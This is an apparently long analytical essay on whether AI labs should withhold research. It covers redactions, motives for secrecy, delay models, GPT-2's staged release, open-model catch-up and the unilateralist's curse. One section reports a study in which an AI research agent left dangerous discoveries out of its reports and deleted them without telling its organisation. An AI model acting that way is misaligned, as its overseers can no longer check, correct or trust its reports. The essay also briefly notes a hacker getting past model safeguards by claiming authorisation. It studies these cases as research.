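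METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement let METR report that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the speed-up in AI R&D is likely to continue.

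Publishing everything would not have settled the matter. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Even so, readers have to trust METR more than they did in 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. That report also had redactions, including some long extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, who worked on it, wrote that none of them affected METR's conclusions.

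On November 22 OpenAI released a piece of its own record. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a measure called log-perplexity for OpenAI's models. It applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and notes the probability it gives to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

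log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability the model assigned to the first correct token, and so on through all *n* tokens. A correct token assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one assigned 90% adds 0.11, so a lower average means better predictions.

OpenAI tested thirteen models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. The typical probability a model assigned to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

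The steeper line is based on less than a year of data. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code was small. The measure also excludes everything a lab does after pretraining, and companies cannot easily compare their scores because they divide text into tokens differently.

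OpenAI still withheld the methods behind the improvement, and Raschka would like to see how much compute each model took. In effect, OpenAI published only that something worked. Pachocki acknowledges that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but considers the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Raschka reads the data as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, which may also give competitors that were unsure whether to keep investing in it a reason to continue. OpenAI therefore accepted some of the risk that Anthropic gave as its reason for redacting.

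The two companies may have been deciding whether to release the same kind of data. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who strongly suspects that the full METR report contains similar scores for Anthropic's models but has no inside knowledge. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, or at least wants Anthropic to explain any objection to the measure.

### Telling a safety motive from a commercial one

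Outsiders often cannot see whether a lab uses a result that it keeps secret, but they can look for other signs of its motive.

Comparing what a lab withholds with the harm it says it fears can help show whether that fear explains its secrecy. A lab worried about misuse should restrict weights, finished tools or dangerous instructions, and should have little reason to hide its energy use. The comparison helps little if the lab says it fears faster progress, because a lab protecting its competitive advantage would hide the same things.

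Another sign of a lab's motives is whether it lets independent evaluators see the withheld material. Evaluators can look for dangers without passing the details to competitors, so a lab that cares about safety has good reason to let them in, and a refusal should make outsiders more suspicious. Granting access is weaker evidence of good motives, because a purely commercial lab might also do so under a confidentiality agreement to improve its reputation.

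How a lab treats unflattering results may be the most useful sign of why it withholds research. If a test shows that a lab's chatbot performs worse than a competitor's, publishing the result wouldn't help anyone build a better model or a weapon. A lab that hides such a result is probably protecting its image or its sales. One exception is a paper on how to break a product's safeguards, which is both embarrassing and useful to attackers. A lab could reasonably delay that paper until it has fixed the problem.

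DeepMind's embargo appears to be commercially motivated. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times described it that way, and it targets papers of strategic value. The stricter publication process also made it harder to publish work that exposes weaknesses in products. Safety reviewers might delay some of the same papers, but they would have no reason to single out those that help competitors.

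Anthropic's treatment of its Mythos model in April 2026 looks more like caution. Transformer reports that Mythos was as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at carrying out cyberattacks, or slightly better. OpenAI released a version of its model to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous uses, while Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Anthropic withheld the source of the danger, the model itself, and gave up sales that a competitor with a similar product could make. It may have gained some publicity in return.

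Anthropic's redactions are harder to judge. It says the information could accelerate other developers. Withholding it for that reason would serve both safety and profit, and the company presumably still uses what it has learned from the same data. In its favour, Anthropic showed METR the evidence and let it publish both an alarming conclusion and a critical companion piece. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

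Anthropic was less frank in the public version of its August risk report than in the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

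The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to the limit. Knowing that Anthropic's figure might be above 2 would hardly have helped a competitor build a better model, so the fear of accelerating others does not explain that omission. Anthropic may have wanted to keep the report simple, or to avoid suggesting that it had crossed its own threshold. The redactions in METR's report are easier to defend, because detailed research data could help a competitor. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. If Anthropic's only concern is that other developers might learn from the data, it should have little objection to sharing that data with legislators in confidence.

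OpenAI's motives for publishing also need scrutiny. Some of its data are unflattering, and Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the data end with a steep improvement that would impress customers and recruits. Pachocki also wants the whole industry to adopt the measure, and a company gains from a shared measure if it expects to do well on it. Nobody outside the labs can check whether OpenAI does well against its competitors, because they have not published comparable scores.

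### When an AI agent withholds the result

All of these cases depend on the lab knowing what it has found. It may not know when the research is done by AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested whether such agents would report dangerous discoveries to the organisation they worked for.

GPT-5.6 and Astra from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, each played the role of an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. Each had to report its progress to the organisation and could send no other message. According to the prompt, these reports often leaked to the military.

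Each prompt listed one main finding and two or three additional ones from mathematics, biology or physics. Kezin and colleagues tried eight main findings in each field, five of which had both beneficial and harmful uses. They never told the model that a finding was dangerous. In one prompt, for example, they wrote only that the agent had proved a fast way to factor large numbers and verified it on 4096-bit inputs. The model had to infer that this would break much of today's encryption.

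GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of the runs it also deleted the result. In one mathematics run, it deleted the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and then reported only the ordinary findings. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted a finding, and when they did, they always disclosed the deletion in the report.

The scenario gave the agent unusually strong reasons to stay silent. It had no secure way to warn anyone, expected a leak, and had been told that no human would rediscover the result. An agent in a real lab could usually alert staff privately, and might then behave differently. The models may also have treated the story as fiction. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents hide results in ordinary research, but they show that one widely used model can do so without being instructed to.

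If an agent deletes a result and hides the deletion, pre-publication review fails because the reviewers don't know the result existed. The lab can't warn the people who depend on the encryption, or check whether the agent was right about the danger or the proof. If the agent admits the deletion, the lab can ask questions and change the agent's instructions. But if that admission leaks, outsiders may learn that a dangerous result exists, which could be enough to make them look for it.

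## What does one lab's silence achieve when others can find the same result?

A lab that withholds a result keeps it from people who would misuse it and also from people who would defend against that misuse. Whether the public ends up safer depends on which group needed the paper more and on how soon someone else finds the same result and posts it.

### Who gains more from publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It considers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. A paper that helps attackers more than defenders can therefore still deserve publication.

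How much a paper helps attackers depends first on counterfactual possession, meaning whether they would have the knowledge even if nobody published it. An attacker might discover it alone or hear it from another attacker, in which case the paper adds little. To use the research, an attacker must also notice the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which could require an afternoon of programming or a large computing budget. Defensive knowledge can also be useful for attack. For example, a description of a system that detects fake text helps a forger evade it.

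Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but could not discover it. Who falls in that zone depends on whether the lab publishes the idea, the code or the weights. A strong idea, unlike code or weights, mostly helps capable teams that would not quite have thought of it themselves.

Defenders may also have the knowledge already. If a technology has one obvious misuse, a paper warning of it is redundant. Otherwise, a warning is more useful when it brings more people to work on a solution, but only if a solution exists and people adopt it. The owner of a website can protect every user with one change to the code, but some weaknesses are much harder to remove, and some attacks are too powerful for any defence to be adequate.

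These factors explain why disclosure usually helps in computer security. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers might well have found a disclosed flaw anyway. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

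Shevlane and Dafoe think AI research is often closer to the locks than to the software, because the weaknesses it exposes are hard to fix. AI systems imitate things that people do, so they tend to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is as hard to change as the trust in eyesight that faked video exploits. Warning the public also does harm, because people who learn to distrust recordings will distrust genuine ones too.

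Automatic detection helps less than it might seem to. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that articles that got past a detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. A detector for cloned voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people. The defenders are also often large technology companies with many AI researchers, who are the most likely to discover a paper's insight without reading it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

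This argument is strongest for fake voices and text. It is weaker for models that are good at hacking, which became a major worry in 2026, because companies can patch the software these models target. But patching has become riskier. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that a freely available model could work backwards from security fixes that a browser's developer had published but not yet delivered to users. Publishing a fix can therefore briefly help attackers.

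Researchers often defend a risky publication by arguing that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude this argument from their framework, since every group could use the others as its excuse. They want each researcher to ask what decision would be best if the whole field made it. That is the right question for people designing a norm. A lab acting alone still needs to know how long withholding a result will keep it from others, especially if the lab is worried about faster progress in capabilities, which the framework does not cover.

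### A simple model of the delay

Suppose that *n* other labs work in the same area. Each finds the result *r* times a year on average and, having found it, publishes it with probability *q*. The labs together publish it *n·r·q* times a year, so the expected wait for the first publication, in years, is:

expected wait = 1 / (*n* · *r* · *q*)

The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose five other labs each find the result at a rate of *r* = 0.5 per year and publish it with probability *q* = 0.4. Together they average one publication per year, so a lab that already holds the result delays its release by an average of 12 months if it stays silent. If a shared norm cuts *q* to 0.1, the average delay is four years. The actual delay can vary widely. Even when the average is 12 months, there is a 22% chance that another lab publishes within three.

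The formula assumes that the labs work independently and equally fast, that their pace stays constant, and that no new labs enter the field. It also assumes that a lab that finds the result and keeps quiet may come across it again, perhaps through a different team, and reconsider publishing it. If each lab decided only once, the result might never come out. The chance that all five would stay silent is 8% when *q* is 0.4 and 59% when *q* is 0.1.

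A single lab's silence achieves more when other labs are silent too. If one of the five others decides never to publish, the expected wait for publication rises from 12 months to 15. A second such lab adds five months, a third ten and a fourth thirty.

Publication is also the wrong thing to measure if the worry is faster progress, because a rival can use the text-ordering trick as soon as the rival discovers it, whether or not anyone publishes. The table shows how long a particular rival waits before finding the result or reading about it, and how leaks affect the public's wait.

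| Expected time until | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Another lab publishes the result | 12 months | 48 months |
| A particular rival has the result | 9 months | 17 months |
| The result is public, if leaks also happen once every two years on average | 8 months | 16 months |

A norm that quadruples the wait for publication less than doubles the rival's wait for the result. Even if nobody ever published, the rival would find it within two years on average. Leaks shorten a wait more when the norm is strong, taking 32 months off a wait of 48 but only four months off a wait of 12.

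Leaks can happen quickly. Stability AI at first let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days. Researchers who change jobs also take ideas with them, even if they leave the code behind. The new employer may keep the ideas secret too, but one more organisation can now publish them.

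News of success encourages other labs to look for the same result, which raises *r* and shortens the wait. If *r* doubled to 1, the wait would fall from 12 months to six. *q* also rises because of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious of several well-meaning groups ends up deciding for all of them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-2 is an example of these pressures. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

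During those nine months OpenAI gave four universities and institutes access to the larger models, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes. Cornell University studied how readily people believe generated disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon tested it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin looked for statistical signs that would identify its text. Partners signed a non-commercial agreement to receive the model, sampled its text through a secure interface, or did both. The agreements took a long time to negotiate, and OpenAI concluded that no single arrangement would suit everyone, though it published a template.

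OpenAI also monitored forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some discussion of misuse, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. The lack of visible misuse could mean either that the delay worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

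Students rebuilt the full GPT-2 model before OpenAI released it. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich with free access to a research computing programme, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. Other researchers persuaded him not to. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their copy in August. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* puts the cost of training that copy at about $50,000 in cloud computing. The public therefore had a comparable model after six months instead of nine.

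Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argue in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. OpenAI came to a similar view. Solaiman and colleagues write that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy once the company had described GPT-2 and released the small version, because motivated people could reproduce the rest. OpenAI had withheld the weights but published the idea, so withholding them could only stop people who lacked $50,000 or the skill to replicate the model, a group that in 2019 probably included most spammers.

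The cost of rebuilding a model also falls quickly. The software developer Simon Willison noted that by 2024, a program by Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

OpenAI could not have calculated the delay before the announcement, because it did not know whether, or how quickly, other labs would develop and publish similar systems. Afterwards it asked about replication efforts but mostly failed to learn how far they had got, because researchers keep unfinished work private. A lab that stays silent to slow others down can therefore rarely estimate *n*, *r* or *q*, partly because other labs keep their own work secret.

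### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

In 2020, OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its main language models, starting with GPT-3, and sold access instead. It still published a paper on GPT-3's design, and about two years later Meta gave researchers a model of the same size, OPT-175B. By then many people knew how to build such a model, but few could pay for it. When a result takes millions of dollars to use, cost prolongs the delay even after others know the method.

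*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models, whose weights anyone can download, took to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later and better relative of GPT-3. The study averaged scores on tests of mathematics, programming, trivia and general knowledge, scaled so that the best result of the period was 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI began selling in March 2023, scored 75.7. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, and its successor, Llama 3.1, scored 86 in July 2024, so open models took about 16 months to overtake GPT-3.5 Turbo.

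People at the time found it hard to predict how open models would progress. In ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, a speaker looking back on the November 2023 release of GPT-4 Turbo said that no open model came close even to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. By December 2024 an open model, DeepSeek V3, scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' scale, against 95.5 for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o.

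OpenAI moved ahead again on September 12, 2024, with o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It did not disclose how it had trained the model, but rivals had clues. Cloutier and colleagues point to an earlier paper on rewarding models for the steps of their reasoning, and to OpenAI's hiring of the researcher Noam Brown. By mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working out an answer. The general direction was already public when o1-preview showed that it worked.

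DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 along with an account of its training method. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the closed models in general ability, which is the time between OpenAI's launch of o1-preview and R1's release. Cloutier and colleagues used harder tests and found R1 still 12 points behind, a gap that DeepSeek closed with an updated version in May, eight and a half months after o1-preview's launch. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at 30 times lower cost.

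OpenAI's silence delayed other labs by four to nine months, depending on the test. The delay ended for the whole field when a single competitor, DeepSeek, published its method. That method may not have been the same as OpenAI's, but the difference mattered little to anyone who wanted to build a reasoning model. There is also little sign that the delay helped safety, since OpenAI was selling the model in the meantime, which gave every rival a reason to hurry.

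Selling a model can also help others copy it through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This may partly explain how labs with little computing power keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers distillation and talent as possible ways to do so, and notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A lab that hides its method but sells the model should expect others to catch up sooner than if it kept both to itself.

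Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models need to catch up has roughly halved with each era of language models. In the current era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. But three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on which models and tests the authors chose for each.

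### The gap at the end of 2026

On December 3, 2026, Raschka compared the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with past closed models on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows every day until another open model outscores Kimi. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

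Other groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability, where a delay matters most for misuse. Two such studies are the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Alexander Barry of Epoch AI.

| Measured by | Ability | How far open models were behind |
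|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about level with a model from the previous December in general ability and one from February in hacking. The gap was therefore shorter in hacking, contrary to most of the table. Developers can also prepare for tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The real gap may therefore be somewhat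 longer than the headline figures.

In the simple model, a four-month wait means that *n·r·q* is 3 a year, three times the illustrative figure. The comparison is rough, because the measured gap starts when a company releases a model, and the company may have known the underlying methods for much longer. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, for example, 218 days before releasing it. Still, a lab that expects silence to keep a result secret for years is probably wrong, and even a six-month embargo like DeepMind's could outlast the secret.

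Competing labs with closed models can catch up faster still. When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* relayed reports that OpenAI was about six months behind on a comparable model. Yet AISI lists Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Labs that read the same papers and buy the same chips tend to reach the same point at about the same time, which contradicts the model's assumption that labs make discoveries independently.

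### What a delay is good for

Mythos Preview also provides the best evidence that a few months can be useful. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious users had a comparable model. About five months after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues judged that the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had released a comparable open model.

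Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic and are describing their employer's decision, and flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. Even so, Shevlane and Dafoe's factors favour a delay in this kind of case, because defenders knew what to look for, remedies existed and software companies could distribute them. Defenders could have done much less with a similar head start on voice cloning.

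Not everyone thinks it is worth trying to gain time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on stronger defences. He cites an inexperienced hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Both models had safeguards, but the hacker told them the work was authorised, and they flagged only ten violations between them in more than a thousand sessions.

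Uren is probably right that such models will become available to everyone. His case also shows that selling a model with safeguards is a much weaker measure than not selling it. Delay can still help, though, because stronger defences take time to build. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare them. Withholding a model and building defences conflict only if a lab's restraint leads governments and companies to relax.

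A delay can also help by giving warning. OpenAI hoped that staged release would let the public get used to text being less trustworthy. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe an "access ratchet", in which a technology becomes steadily easier to misuse and does not become harder to misuse again. They point out that face-swapping in live video had existed for three years by 2019 without becoming an easy product, which made harmful use much less likely. Early in that process, a delay gives platforms and telephone companies time to build protections, but withholding another paper achieves little once criminals have a convenient, profitable tool.

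GPT-2 also started an argument about norms, which may have been the most lasting effect of OpenAI's restraint. Grover's developers released it in steps and gave other researchers early access. The company Hugging Face withheld some of its own language models. Leahy's change of mind shows that discussion alone can lower *q*. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, drew the opposite lesson. He at first criticised OpenAI on the grounds that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he accepted that there were dangers but argued that they called for more openness.

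If the worry is that capabilities will advance faster, withholding the text-ordering trick for a year helps only if someone uses that year to make powerful models safer or to agree on rules for them.

### What silence costs

Outsiders cannot test a model they do not have. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, but warns that auditors may fear losing early access if they share unflattering results. It suggests that a neutral board choose who gets access. OpenAI chose its four GPT-2 partners itself. Their findings were useful, but nobody outside could tell which questions other researchers would have asked.

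Silence also delays safety work. AISI warns that releasing open weights creates a permanent risk of misuse, but it also notes that some safety research, including some by its own staff, requires access to the weights. Defenders can lose out too. When Hugging Face investigated a recent breach involving OpenAI's models, it used the open model GLM-5.2 because leading American models refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and its competitors had restricted what their models would do rather than withholding the models, but the result was the same for legitimate users, who could not get the ability they needed from the companies that had the most of it.

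Restricting access also concentrates power. The Council on Foreign Relations describes Project Glasswing as an elite consortium of a few dozen organisations, among them Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Such companies maintain software that billions of people use, so including them protects many others. But they also learn about dangerous flaws before smaller competitors do, and a hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program has to wait. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the restrictions denied defenders the best model just as attackers were gaining open models that were almost as good.

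That complaint gets stronger as open models catch up. A restricted model gives its chosen users a large advantage over attackers when open models are a year behind, but when the gap is three months, everyone left out of the programme has almost no time to prepare after it ends. The lab can admit more defenders, though each additional partner makes a hack or leak more likely, as Solaiman and colleagues noted about GPT-2.

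## Can a voluntary policy work when authors can publish elsewhere?

An agreement among researchers to withhold dangerous results applies only to those who join it. Someone outside the agreement may find the same result and post it, and a member may change their mind and do the same. Whether a result stays private therefore depends mainly on the people most eager to publish it, and a voluntary policy offers no obvious way to stop them.

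### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) imagines a case in which scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences, or help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

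Each scientist in this story means well and estimates what publication would do for the common good, but the estimates contain errors, and the scientist with the most favourable one decides for the whole group. Similarly, at auctions, the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. As the group grows, the average estimate usually gets closer to the truth, but the highest one moves further above it.

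Suppose that *N* people could each publish a result that would in fact do harm, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. One person stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If they all judge independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

When the harm from publishing a result is about as large as the typical error in people's estimates of it, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. If four people can each publish the result, at least one of them will do so about half the time. With 20 people, that rises to 97%.

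The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one of ten reviewers at a lab can veto a paper, the most pessimistic reviewer decides, and the lab will withhold harmless work. A lab that wants accurate pre-publication review should therefore not require unanimous approval.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias towards action. They suggest several ways to do this.

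People could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If five labs had each found the text-ordering trick, one might learn from the other four about a danger it had missed. But the labs would have to tell one another about the trick, which the cautious ones want to avoid, and none of them knows who else has found it. Some disagreements would also remain after a full discussion.

A researcher can instead correct for the bias privately. A sensible bidder in an auction offers less than her own estimate of an item's value, because winning would mean that everyone else valued it less. Similarly, a researcher can ask what a result is probably worth if everyone else who has it has chosen not to publish. In one version of the model, if only one researcher could publish, she should do so whenever her estimate is above zero. If two could, each should publish only if her estimate is at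 least 0.54 times the typical error. With four, the threshold rises to the typical error. Few people can do this calculation for a real paper, and it requires guessing how many others have the result.

People can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what they do, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". Letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias, but nobody would accept that rule. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how one would go. In a simulation with five people, an actual majority vote did almost as well as deciding with perfect knowledge.

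A vote needs a rule for who can take part. If only people who could publish the result can vote, this excludes anyone who thought the research was a bad idea and never learned how to do it. In machine learning, that would exclude many of the safety researchers who deliberately avoid capabilities research. There is also a case for excluding anyone who intends to publish whatever the outcome, since they would influence the others without giving anything up.

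### Objections to deferring

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse is weaker than it looks because it afflicts only people who act on their own impression and ignore what other people's silence implies. In the post's main example, 15 researchers each judge a paper correctly 75% of the time, and publishing a harmful paper is exactly as bad as losing a good one. If they all followed their impressions, at least one of them would publish a harmful paper 99% of the time. Fully rational researchers who judged the paper good would each publish it with a probability of only about 15%. A harmful paper would then be published 43% of the time, and a good one would go unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote would make either mistake less than 2% of the time.

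The post cites evidence that companies bidding in federal auctions allow for the winner's curse, so a large lab might make a similar correction. Few individual authors would use a lottery to decide whether to publish. Even perfectly rational people do much worse deciding alone than by voting, so the comparison still favours a collective decision.

Another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people already conform too much. Dissenters lose money, friends and promotions, and a general principle of deference would discourage people like Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with the same access presumably thought it wrong. But they argue that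 successful rebels are easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. They also suggest that scholars were once too deferential and that the curse may have offset this, whereas modern science rewards originality and being first.

That reply fits academic machine learning well, since nearly all the rewards there already favour publishing. It fits a secretive company less well, because an employee who wants to reveal that a model is unsafe already faces strong pressure to conform, and a duty to defer would add to that pressure.

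Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often make it unnecessary. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong would worry about the curse in three cases where later checks are missing: rare catastrophes, weak regulation and new technologies. He puts future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three. His distinction also applies to different parts of the same result. A company that trains a model with a risky method can still test the model before selling it, but no later stage can catch a mistake once the method itself is in a preprint.

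### Who joins matters more than how many

Some researchers are more likely to publish than others. Suppose 20 people could publish a hazardous result. Sixteen are careful, and each has a 2% chance of publishing it. The other four are eager, and each has a 30% chance. The probability that all 20 stay silent is 0.98¹⁶ × 0.7⁴, or 17%, so there is an 83% chance that at least one publishes.

| Who signs a policy of silence and keeps to it | Chance that somebody publishes |
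|---|---|
| Nobody | 83% |
| All 16 careful people | 76% |
| One eager person | 75% |
| All four eager people | 28% |

A policy that 80% of the field has signed lowers the risk by only seven percentage points. Getting a single eager researcher to sign lowers it slightly more. Careful researchers tend to sign voluntary policies first because they give up the least by doing so. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of what a policy achieves.

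Membership could still have an indirect effect, though much depends on whether the eager people care what the careful ones think. If the example of the 16 lowered each eager person's chance of publishing from 30% to 20%, the risk would drop to 59%.

A partial policy can also work well for results that few people could find. If the four eager people lacked the computing power to make the discovery, the 16 signatures would cut the risk from 28% to zero. A policy that cannot prevent publication may still help by delaying it, if the delay is valuable. If the percentages are chances per year, the same reasoning as in the earlier model shows that the 16 signatures lengthen the average wait from about seven months to just over eight. In a field of four careful people and one eager one, the four careful people's signatures lengthen it from 27 months to 34.

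These figures are invented, and real researchers influence one another. But scientists in other fields have tried voluntary restraint, and their experience shows how people who are eager to go ahead respond to it.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, began to worry about nuclear weapons years before anyone knew how to build them. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought his ideas unworkable and found secrecy alien. Szilard had taken out patents to control how others used his work, and the physicists suspected he wanted money.

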